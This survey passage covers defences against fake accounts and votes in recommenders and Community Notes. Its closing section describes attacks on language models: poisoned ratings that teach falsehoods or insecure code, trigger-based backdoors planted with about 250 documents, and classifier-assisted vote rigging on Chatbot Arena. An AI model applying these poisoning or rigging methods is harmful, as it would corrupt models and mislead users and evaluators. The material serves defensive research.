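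SybilLimit proposes that new users make at least five links before their votes count. Users with fewer links could still use the service. That may be acceptable for a vote on news stories, but a recommender that ignored their viewing would learn little about what they like.

Schoenebeck and colleagues propose certifying only the well-connected core of the network. They assume a random share of honest users will befriend any fake and the rest will refuse. They also assume that people close in location, age or interests are likely to know one another. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 people, of whom 20 accept anyone. A fake can befriend at most those 20, while a genuine resident may know 50. An account with enough friends in one neighbourhood is therefore probably real, however many links fakes have to honest users elsewhere.

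Under these assumptions, the method can certify the core without accepting any fakes. It leaves honest people outside the core unclassified, because the network data alone isn't enough to distinguish them from fakes. An attacker could break the randomness assumption by paying most of one neighbourhood to accept requests.

### Few people vote on each item

Even one fake vote per attack edge can be too many, because few honest users vote on a typical item. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) estimates that only 0.1 to 1 per cent do, which is 1,000 to 10,000 votes on a platform with a million users.

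If each user has ten friends, an attacker who hijacks 1,000 accounts, or 0.1 per cent of the total, gains about 10,000 attack edges, because every friendship of a hijacked account becomes one. The attacker can then match the honest votes even at the higher turnout. At the lower turnout, 100 hijacked accounts are enough. SumUp depends on low turnout to keep the high-capacity region around the collector small, but low turnout also makes honest voters easier to outvote. *DSybil* instead relies on trust learned from accounts' past votes.

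### Identity checks and proof of personhood

A company can also try to limit each person to one account. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. In practice, someone has to check each person's identity manually or face to face, and the authority must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

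*Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the same system. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name. In one design, everyone attends a local meeting at the same hour, so nobody can attend two. This meets Douceur's requirement that everyone take the test simultaneously, but it excludes people who can't attend.

Stricter account verification makes an attack more expensive. If verifying each account cost $4.93, the Japanese average, the 1,601 accounts in the trending-page example would cost about $7,900. But Yu, Shi and colleagues warn that asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and drives users away. Some people have neither. A platform could let everyone watch but count only verified accounts in its rankings, though it would then learn less about people who can't or won't verify.

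Personhood checks don't stop people from renting out their accounts. A click-farm worker with one verified account would pass them. If renting such an account costs less than creating a new one, the rental price determines the cost of the attack.

An attacker can also get accounts without paying for them by hijacking other people's computers. Yu, Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a botnet can contain 100,000 computers. Suppose each gives the attacker one verified account. If 0.1 to 1 per cent of honest users vote on an item, a platform would need 10 to 100 million honest users to match the attacker's 100,000 votes.

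## Weighting accounts by their track record

A hundred thousand hijacked accounts can outvote honest users only if every account counts equally. A recommender can instead give each account a *trust weight*, a number based on its past behaviour that sets how much its signals count. If an account's earlier signals predicted what a person went on to like, its next signal gets more influence over that person's recommendations. Unlike the social-network defences, this works on services where users have no friend connections.

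### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm that weights accounts by their track record, with a guarantee. It protects one person at a time, say Ana. Ratings of a video arrive one after another, and each changes the system's prediction of whether Ana will like it. When Ana later rates the video, the system checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction towards her verdict or away from it.

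Every account starts with a limit of $c/n$ on the damage it can do to predictions, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage the designer will accept. The limit rises when the account's ratings improve predictions and falls when they make them worse. The system shrinks the effect of each rating so that even a wrong one can't do more damage than the account's current limit.

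Suppose the system measures error as the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if Ana likes the video and 0 if she doesn't. The prediction is 0.5, and an account's rating would raise it to 0.9. While its allowance $a$ is below 1, the account moves the prediction only a fraction $a$ of the way to 0.9. If Ana likes the video, the full move would have cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the account gains $0.24a$, which multiplies its allowance by 1.24. If she dislikes it, the full move would have raised the error to 0.81, so the account loses $0.56a$, which multiplies its allowance by 0.44.

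With $n$ = 1,000 and $c$ = 1, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. The allowance never falls below zero, so a fake account can worsen predictions by at most 0.001 more than it improves them. For example, it could improve predictions by 0.3 in total and then worsen them by 0.301. A thousand fakes can therefore add at most 1 to Ana's total error over all the videos she ever rates, equivalent to making one perfect prediction completely wrong. This limit holds however few honest raters there are. With 10,000 fakes, it would be 10.

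#### What honest raters lose

An honest newcomer also starts with 0.001. In the example, an account that is always right needs 33 ratings to reach full influence, and until then the system ignores much of the useful information in its ratings. If the designer prepares for a million fakes instead of a thousand, the wait only doubles, to 65 ratings, because the allowance grows by multiplication. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater, added up over all items, is at most of the order $\log(n/c)$.

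They also prove that any method with the same robustness must lose about this much in the worst case. The proof uses fakes that rate at random. About one in 1,000 accounts that rate by coin toss will be right ten times in a row, and about one in a million will be right 20 times in a row. A system can't distinguish these lucky guessers from honest experts with the same record, so if it limits the guessers it has to limit the experts too.

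This loss grows without limit as $n$ does. In this model, a recommender that kept the damage below a fixed amount against any number of fakes would have to discard all the information from honest raters.

#### Credit for arriving first

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. Suppose a group of fake accounts praise an obviously good video minutes before its real fans do. The prediction improves, and the fakes earn allowance that the fans would otherwise have earned. Later the fakes use it to promote a bad video. By the algorithm's measure their help and harm nearly cancel out, but Ana was only harmed, because the fans would have improved the prediction anyway. Yu, Shi and colleagues make this objection to rewards that depend on voting order. Resnick and Sami acknowledge a related gap, which is that an attacker who knows the recommender's formula can rate one item to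 distort how the system uses later ratings.

### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues designed DSybil to give no credit for votes that Ana didn't need. It suits a site like Digg, where she picks a few news stories from the day's supply and finds each one good or bad. Accounts can vote for a story but not against it, and all of them start with no trust. For each recommendation, DSybil does the following:

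1. Add up the trust of each story's voters. If any story has a total of at least 1, recommend one of those. Otherwise, recommend a story at random.
2. If Ana dislikes the story, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.
3. If she likes it and its total was below 1, divide 0.5 equally among its voters who have no trust, then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If she likes it and its total was already 1 or more, change nothing.

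The fourth rule stops fakes from building up trust by voting for stories that trusted accounts already support. It also hurts honest voters, since attackers can add votes to a good story until its total reaches 1, which stops everyone from gaining trust. Yu, Shi and colleagues accept this drawback and show that if DSybil rewarded votes for any good story, the possible damage would grow in proportion to the number of fakes.

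With the rules as they are, the expected number of bad stories that Ana reads is at most of the order

$$D \log M$$

where $M$ is the largest number of fakes that vote on any one story. $D$ is the smallest number of honest people with Ana's taste who, between them, voted for a large share of the good stories, such as 60 per cent.

The logarithm arises because trust doubles. When Ana first finds a good story that one of these $D$ people voted for, that person may have to share the 0.5 with $M$ fakes and so gets very little, but their trust doubles each time this happens again. If up to $W$ honest people vote on a story, this can happen at most $\log_2 4(W+M)$ times, rounded up, before that person's vote is enough to get a story recommended. On Digg, $W$ was 30,720, so the limit is 17 times with 1,000 fakes and 36 times with 10 billion. Fakes can gain trust only from good stories that Ana finds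 at random, and they lose at least 0.5 of it whenever their votes get her to read a bad one.

#### The Digg calculation

Yu, Shi and colleagues applied the bound to votes by about 497,000 Digg users in the year ending July 2008. They assumed that only one user in 100 shared Ana's taste. Even so, fewer than five people were enough to cover 60 per cent of the 36,103 stories, because a few users voted far more than the rest. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240 people.

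In the test, Ana reads 20 stories a day from a choice of 200, half of them bad. The average good story has 1,239 honest votes, about 12 of them from people who share her taste.

| When the worst possible attack starts | Bad recommendations, with up to 10 billion fake voters per story |
|---|---|
| Before Ana's first day | At most about 12% |
| After one day | At most about 6% |
| After a month | At most about 4% |
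| Never | 1.3% |

The first three figures are calculated limits, since nobody knows what the worst attack would be. The simulated attacks did less damage. The researchers had to invent the bad stories, because Digg's data included only votes in favour.

#### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility result

DSybil can face an unlimited number of fakes over time, but only $M$ of them may vote on any one story. If $M$ were unlimited, the bound would be infinite, as Resnick and Sami's result suggests. To limit $M$, Yu, Shi and colleagues propose that once a story has, say, a billion votes, every account must solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week. Casting 10 billion votes would then take a botnet of about a million computers.

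DSybil also assumes that a few people share Ana's taste and seldom vote for stories she dislikes. More voting by those people helps far more than adding honest users does. If every honest user voted ten times as often, $D$ and the bound would both fall by roughly 90%. Having ten times as many honest users with the same habits would lower the bound by only about 10%.

The hardest assumption for a video platform to meet is that a fixed share $p$ of the items is good, so that random recommendations soon find some. The full bound includes the factor $(1+2p)/p$, which is 4 if half of the items are good, as in the Digg test, but 102 if one in 100 is. A viewer would probably leave before watching that many random videos.

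### Christiano's reputation protocol

Both methods work only if the same accounts advise Ana repeatedly. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a harder case, in which only a few people know anything about each decision and Ana may never meet the same adviser twice.

The protocol stores a probability $P$ for each pair of participants, which may be two users or a user and an item. When someone proposes an interaction, such as Ana watching a film, the protocol allows it with that probability. Every $P$ starts at 1. After each interaction the user reports a payoff between −1 and 1, and a learning algorithm updates the table:

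$$P \leftarrow P - CP + J(1-P)$$

Here $C$ and $J$ are the algorithm's current estimates of how strongly to separate or join the pair. Over many small updates, the algorithm keeps people and items that do well together connected and gradually separates the rest.

Christiano proves that, for any group of honest users and the items that suit them, the users' total payoff will be at least what they would have got by interacting only within the group, minus a loss of the order $\sqrt[3]{NT^2}$, for $N$ participants and $T$ proposed interactions. The guarantee covers every such group at once, so jazz fans and football fans are both protected, although group membership is not an input to the protocol. The published version, Christiano (2016), emphasises that the protocol works even when most users are malicious.

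Small groups need more interactions per member before the guarantee becomes useful. With 1,000 interactions per participant, and ignoring constants, the loss is about 100 per participant, or a tenth of the largest possible payoff. But if the group makes up only a tenth of the participants, its members bear the whole loss, which is 1,000 each, as much as they could have gained. They need about a million interactions each before the loss falls to a tenth of their largest possible payoff.

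Any protocol will incur some loss, because dishonest participants can do harm before there is enough evidence to identify them. Christiano's lower bound on the loss is of the order $\sqrt{NT}$, or about 32 per participant in the same example, so a better protocol may exist.

The protocol needs to recognise returning accounts, as any login system does, but doesn't require each person to have only one. It has two practical drawbacks for a recommender. It accepts or rejects proposals rather than choosing the best of a thousand films. Each update also involves a $3N \times 3N$ matrix, which would have about $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries for a service with a billion accounts.

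### Community Notes

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, is a large working system in which an account's history affects how its next vote counts. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the system is a form of matrix factorisation, which predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

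$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's score is $i_n$, and X normally publishes a note only if its score is above 0.40. If all of a note's supporters have similar viewpoints, the term $f_u f_n$ accounts for their support and the score stays low, so a high score requires support from people who usually disagree with each other.

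Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the core model gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for leniency and viewpoint. A rater's history therefore affects the model mainly as evidence of their viewpoint rather than their judgement.

#### Suppressing good notes

A separate filter removes raters whose ratings often conflict with the final decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested it on simulated data with 10,750 raters, some of whom marked down every note that deserved publication. The filter removed most of these bad raters when they made up less than a tenth of the total. At about 12 per cent, they had enough votes to change the decisions, so their ratings no longer conflicted with the outcome. The filter stopped working, and no helpful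 notes were published.

Goyal and colleagues' data from 2024 include 412,381 active raters, so 12 per cent would be about 49,500 accounts. The simulated system left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished even when every rater was honest, so attackers were not the only cause of its failures.

#### Promoting bad notes

Promoting a single bad note takes far fewer accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and X's Community Notes team, describes a two-stage attack. The attacker's accounts first rate ordinary notes so that the model assigns the accounts a wide range of viewpoints. Then they all rate the target note as helpful, which looks like agreement between opponents.

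The researchers simulated the first stage with 100 accounts that rated 100 notes each. A small neural network predicted each note's score and viewpoint from its text, and the accounts voted accordingly. The accounts ended up with viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, most of the intended range. The researchers then calculated how many recent notes would need fewer than ten more ratings to rise above the publication threshold.

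| Note's score before the attack | Share that could be pushed over, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not yet above the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 7.0 per cent figure fits the demonstrated attack better than the paper's headline figure of 10.7 per cent, which assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached. Selvam and colleagues put the cost at about $30.50 per note, nearly all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month.

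They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. The model in effect fits a line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and the score depends on the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose everyone so far has a viewpoint near −0.5 and rated the note helpful. A "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 makes the line steeper, which raises its height at zero.

These results cover only the core model. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters. Both checks should be more likely to catch an attacker who reuses accounts across many notes than one who targets a single note. X also requires helpful ratings from both sides of the viewpoint scale, but the first stage of the attack already provides those.

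In response, X deployed a new safeguard that recalculates each note's score using only ratings X had requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, and the $30 attack would cost about $3,000.

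#### Adding a weight for judgement

Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying $i_n$ in the model by $\rho_u$, a trust weight for each rater. A rater's weight is high if their ratings, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, follow the scores the model learns from everyone's ratings. In 45 million real ratings, the middle 98 per cent of raters had between 0.48 and 1.45 times the usual influence. The weighted model needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers judged accuracy by each model's own later estimates, so this test would not reveal a model that was consistently wrong.

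They also simulated coordinated attacks, in which groups of 10 to 80 raters with similar viewpoints marked down good notes from the other side. Trust weights reduced the shift in those notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent. The protection was partial because the attackers were real accounts with at least 50 earlier ratings, and many had earned normal weights before the attack began. Hijacked accounts would have the same advantage.

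### Tournesol

Tournesol, a platform where volunteers judge videos, bases trust on identity. According to *Tournesol* (2021), the platform verifies email addresses from trusted domains to keep out people with many accounts. *Solidago* (2022), which describes the scoring system, gives the World Health Organization's who.int as a typical trusted domain and proton.me, where anyone can open several addresses, as an untrusted one. Since few people have a trusted address, users can also vouch for one another. As Douceur showed, unrestricted vouching would let a few accounts admit any number of fakes, so the system has to limit how much trust each user can pass on.

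Trust based on identity doesn't penalise unusual opinions, and a newcomer with the right address has it from the first day. But it gives a careless or dishonest judge the same trust as a careful one at the same institution. *Tournesol* therefore also aims for scoring in which a hostile minority can't control the results and contributors do best by reporting their true preferences.

### When the track record consists of views and clicks

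Resnick and Sami intended their method to cover behaviour such as browsing and buying as well as ratings. Yu, Shi and colleagues suggest that reading time could replace Ana's verdict on a story. All of these methods rely on that verdict to determine which accounts gain trust. If Ana falls asleep while videos play, every account that promoted them gets credit. An attacker who hijacks her account can play the videos that fake accounts promoted, making those accounts look like excellent judges of her taste.

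Even accidental errors in recording reactions slow the rate at which accounts earn trust. In the Influence Limiter example, ten right ratings multiply an account's allowance by about 8.6. If two of Ana's ten reactions are recorded wrongly, the account gains eight times and loses twice, and its allowance grows by only 8 per cent. Judging ratings by watch fraction would be even worse, because on Kuaishou it didn't distinguish unwanted videos from the rest. Accounts could then earn trust by promoting videos that people finish but don't want.

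A platform also learns nothing about videos it never shows. If only low-trust accounts like a new video, the recommender may not show it to Ana, and those accounts can't earn trust from her reaction. Resnick and Sami list this selection bias as an open problem. DSybil's random recommendations avoid it, but she sees more bad items as a result.

Whether a method discounts minority tastes depends on whose reactions set the weights. Goyal and colleagues propose weights that are the same for every reader and reward agreement with the general estimate of quality. They found almost no link between a rater's weight and the strength of their political viewpoint, which is reassuring for fact-checking. For music, though, such a weight could penalise people who love a genre that most listeners dislike. The Influence Limiter and DSybil avoid this by calculating separate weights for each person, so a fan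 of obscure jazz can have great influence over another fan and none over anyone else. But each new user then starts without trusted advisers. Sharing weights between similar users would help, and Resnick and Sami list doing so safely as another open problem.

A trial period doesn't stop attackers who are patient enough to earn trust before they abuse it. If a platform ignores each account's first ten votes and then trusts those with a good record, a fake account can vote for ten good items, which doesn't help Ana because those votes are ignored, and then cheat on the eleventh. It is better for an account to lose trust when it misleads her, as in the Influence Limiter and DSybil. The attacker then has to keep earning trust back, which in DSybil means finding good items for Ana before the accounts she already trusts do.

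A good track record is especially easy to build with implicit feedback. Software can play the week's most popular songs all day, and most listeners will like some of them. A recommender that rewarded those plays would soon give bots' accounts a high weight, so it should credit accounts only for predictions that it couldn't already have made from popularity.

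## Fabricated votes in the training and ranking of language models

Many chatbots let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some services show two answers and ask which is better. Companies use these votes to train and rank language models, so fake votes can corrupt both the training and the rankings.

### From a vote to a training example or a score

A thumbs-up produces a record of the prompt, the answer and the rating. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains directly on such records, making approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely while keeping the model close to its starting point. A choice between two answers produces a pair of preferred and rejected answers, which engineers can use for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or to train a reward model.

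Leaderboards also use pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, a user writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one and then learns their names. Arena gives each model a score $r$, chosen to make the recorded votes as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_b - r_a)/400}}$$

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 64 per cent of their contests.

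A vote is a more deliberate signal than a view, because a video can keep playing after the viewer falls asleep. But a suspicious view of a popular video can be compared with millions of others, whereas a typical prompt comes from one person and gets at most one vote. That person also chooses the prompt, and so chooses which of the model's behaviours the vote will affect. They can get the model to write something new and then reward it, while someone who buys views can promote only existing videos.

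### Feedback from an ordinary user

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues from MIT and IBM tested whether users could teach a model falsehoods this way. In the main experiments, they trained an open 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10 per cent of them poisoned.

They first estimated an upper bound on the attack's effect by writing the poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. After training, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93 per cent of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

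An ordinary user controls only the prompts and the ratings. The model has to produce the falsehood itself before the attacker can approve it. Under this restriction the results were weaker:

| What the attacker promoted | False or insecure option chosen, before | Same, after | Open-ended answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented animals | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts | Little effect |
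| Fake financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Little effect |
| Insecure code | – | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. The model's results of 51 and 53 per cent therefore show no clear preference for the right answer, rather than a firm preference for the wrong one. The fake news result is much stronger.

Open-ended questions are closer to how people use a chatbot. The attack failed on these questions for invented animals and fake news in data sets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 per cent were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 per cent of answers contained the falsehood. The attack needed only the standard 200 poisoned examples to make the model produce insecure code. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make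 it accept a new fact.

The attack was also weaker with DPO. The paper reports an effect of 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones. It calls this comparable to KTO, although the effect with KTO was 51 to 65 per cent on the same data.

These experiments did not filter the ratings before training on them. A provider could easily notice one account praising the same odd claim 200 times, but Hillel and colleagues could not examine the safeguards in commercial systems. They got GPT-5 to produce the attacker's text in 43 per cent of attempts, but they could not train it on the ratings, so this result shows only that a stronger model can be made to produce the text.

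### Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena

In January 2025 two groups published simulated attacks on Arena's leaderboard, both using about 1.7 million past votes. Neither group cast fake votes on the real site.

Arena hides the models' names to prevent biased voting, but models have recognisable styles. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, describes a simple classifier trained on the words in each answer. With well-chosen prompts, it was more than 95 per cent accurate at detecting whether a particular model had written an answer. In the researchers' simulation, an attacker voted for the target model whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise abstained.

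| Change in the target's rank | Fake votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

If Arena picks pairs at random, a given model appears in only two of every 129 contests, so the attacker needs about 65 prompts per vote. According to the study, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That holds for six of the eight one-place moves within its top five, but moving the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 votes.

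Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack, which also uses the contests where the target doesn't appear. It works because Arena fits all the scores together. Suppose model A wins 64 per cent of its contests with C, and B wins 60 per cent of its contests with D. C and D have each won 50 of their 100 contests with each other, so their scores are equal and A is about 30 points ahead of B. Ten fake votes for D over C raise D to about 32 points above C. B's wins over D now look more impressive, and B overtakes A, although no fake vote involved either of them. (On Arena, each model meets many others, which makes any one link less important.)

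When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes of this kind raised a target by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. Adding 100,000 votes by other users reduced the gain by about one place. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to use a classifier to identify the models. The average gain was then five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one who saw only the public scores. This test had only 25 models and 23,000 past votes, so each fake vote had more effect than it would on the full leaderboard.

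The headline figures, hundreds of votes in one study and about a thousand in the other, are counted differently. Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker enters, while the Google-led study counts only those in which the attacker votes. The Google-led study's prompt counts are comparable to Min and colleagues' figures, and they run to tens of thousands for most moves near the top of the ranking.

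A ranking based on votes is fragile when the margins between models are small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of votes can change the top places. A filter for fabricated votes could therefore also change the order if it wrongly discards a few genuine ones.

### Defending the leaderboard

When the researchers contacted Arena in August 2024, it already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and some detection of malicious users. It then began adding logins and further tests to block bots. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

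The Google-led study estimates the cost of an attack with $N$ prompts as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{classifier}}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts that each account may submit. The classifier cost $440. Suppose an attacker needs 18,000 prompts, each account may submit 50, and accounts cost 11 cents, the average price of verifying one on TikTok. The 360 accounts cost about $40, so a login adds little unless accounts are much more expensive.

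Accepting each prompt only once looks far more effective. The study estimates that training a classifier for a new prompt costs $2.20, or $39,600 for 18,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so an attacker may be able to avoid most of this expense.

Arena can also look for accounts whose votes differ from what most users prefer. This catches attackers who vote at random when the target model is absent, but they can avoid detection by following the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly wrong scores would expose these attackers but also misinform everyone else. Min and colleagues evaded a similar detector by casting about 20 per cent of their votes normally. The detection rate fell to 20 per cent, and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its gain.

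They also tried discarding votes for a model that past results gave less than a 30 per cent chance of winning, but their attacks still gained six or seven places. Worse, such a filter removes honest votes. If one model's true win rate against another is 75 per cent, deleting every upset makes it appear to always win. Recommenders that drop high-loss records can similarly discard records of unusual tastes.

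#### Arena's current safeguards

In July 2025 the site then called LMArena strengthened two filters, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). One limits the number of votes kept on the most repeated prompts and removes about 10 per cent of all votes. The other removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4 per cent. In September 2025 the site began removing votes by users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, but the changelog gives no figure for these.

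According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, and the rankings hardly changed. That could mean there were few fake votes, or that the filters miss them. Since March, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos.

New models remain the easiest targets. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard and lets Arena show new models more often. An attacker targeting a new model would encounter it more often and have fewer genuine votes to outweigh. Arena also publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which lets outsiders check the results. However, Min and colleagues' attacks worked better with access to the voting history.

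Companies may not need a classifier to recognise their own unreleased models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Arena told providers the aliases under which it tested their models, which might make manipulation easier. The paper does not investigate whether anyone exploited this. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and defended the platform's integrity in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

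#### Incidents and bets

A leaderboard can mislead even when every vote is genuine. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard, customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena changed its policies and added the publicly released version for comparison. No vote filter could have caught the problem, because the votes reflected real preferences, but for a different model from the one Meta had released.

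Betting gives outsiders a reason to cast fake votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The bet pays out according to Arena's text leaderboard at noon, Eastern Time, on 31 December, so an attacker needs to distort the ranking only until then. Castle is a security company and benefits from worry about bots, but the incentive is real.

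This has already gone wrong in music. In June 2026, Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart while the betting site Kalshi was taking bets on whether he would have a number one. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets. There is no public proof that a bettor bought the streams, and no evidence that Todd was involved.

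### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Providers might hope that millions of honest ratings will dilute the fake ones. Recent experiments show that this can fail.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which in this case made the model write gibberish. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which reduced the poisoned share from 0.0035 to 0.00016 per cent.

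The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, even as they raised the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Hillel and colleagues found a similar effect with ratings. After training on 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, their model chose the fake news 73 per cent of the time. They suggest that most honest feedback does little to counteract the poisoned ratings because it concerns other subjects.

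If that is right, the effect of fake records depends on their share of the records about the same subject. Suppose 100 fake ratings support a false story about a small company, and ten honest ratings reject it. The fakes are about 1 per cent of a data set of 10,000 but 91 per cent of the ratings on that story. For the same reason, promoting a niche video takes few fake views. On a leaderboard, by contrast, honest votes on a model directly offset fake ones, so a large number of honest votes does help.

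Clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, the copy responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

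They explain this by the contrast that the clean lists supply. If every example involves both a number task and the name Michael, training has no basis for linking German to the name rather than the task. Clean examples pair the task alone with answers that are not in German, so the model can learn to link German to the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but neither the number nor the share predicted its success. With 30,000 examples in total, German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned and fell to zero when all were. A provider that tests a suspicious batch of data in isolation could therefore find it harmless.

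Other results make a universal threshold unlikely:

- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated slanted public comments in training data. In a model with 65 million parameters, raising the poisoned share of the text from 0.001 to 0.1 per cent increased the shift towards the favoured answer from 3.0 to 18.6 percentage points. The number and the share rose together, so this comparison cannot separate them.
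- *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison changes during training and with the size of the model.
- Yang, Xu and Lai, whose robust version of DPO appeared earlier, cite a proof that misleading a model by adding preference pairs may take a large number of them. Flipping a few well-chosen labels can be enough, but an ordinary user can only add ratings.

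Later training can also weaken the effects of poisoned data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but they did not test whether their backdoors would remain after a company's full safety training. In the study of slanted comments, instruction tuning left about 40 per cent of the effect in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

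### Which defences carry over from recommenders

Limits on each account can be applied directly to chatbot feedback, but they are just as weak when accounts are cheap. Group detection is harder to apply. CopyCatch and LEAS detect accounts that act on the same pages or videos, but chatbot users rarely enter the same prompt. Attackers can also word one false claim in many ways, so a detector would have to compare meanings instead of counting shared targets. Medians and trimmed means require several ratings of the same answer, which providers seldom have.

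Judging voters by their track records is easier on a leaderboard, where everyone votes on the same models, than in private chats. But this method favors voters who agree with the majority, and an attacker can do that by copying the public ranking.

A better approach could follow X's safeguard for Community Notes, which relies on ratings that X requested. A provider could select prompts, ask several randomly chosen users to judge each answer, and check whether their judgments agree with the voluntary ratings. The prompts would have to come from people who had agreed to share them, so they might not represent what users ask in private.

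Chatbot providers also have advantages that video platforms lack. They can inspect the answer that a rating would reinforce, for example by scanning code for known security flaws. If they retrain in batches, as Hillel and colleagues describe, they can clean the ratings before the model learns from them and compare the new model with the old one before releasing it. General tests are not enough for this comparison, as the score of 62.9 per cent showed, so it has to cover the subjects of the ratings. Even then, it can miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.

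Some votes also affect products other than the one where people cast them. Arena (2026) has used more than 5 million votes to build Max, which sends each prompt to the model it rates most capable of answering. Arena also runs Agent Arena, which ranks models partly by implicit feedback, such as whether users download a file or try again. An attacker there could fake behaviour instead of votes.

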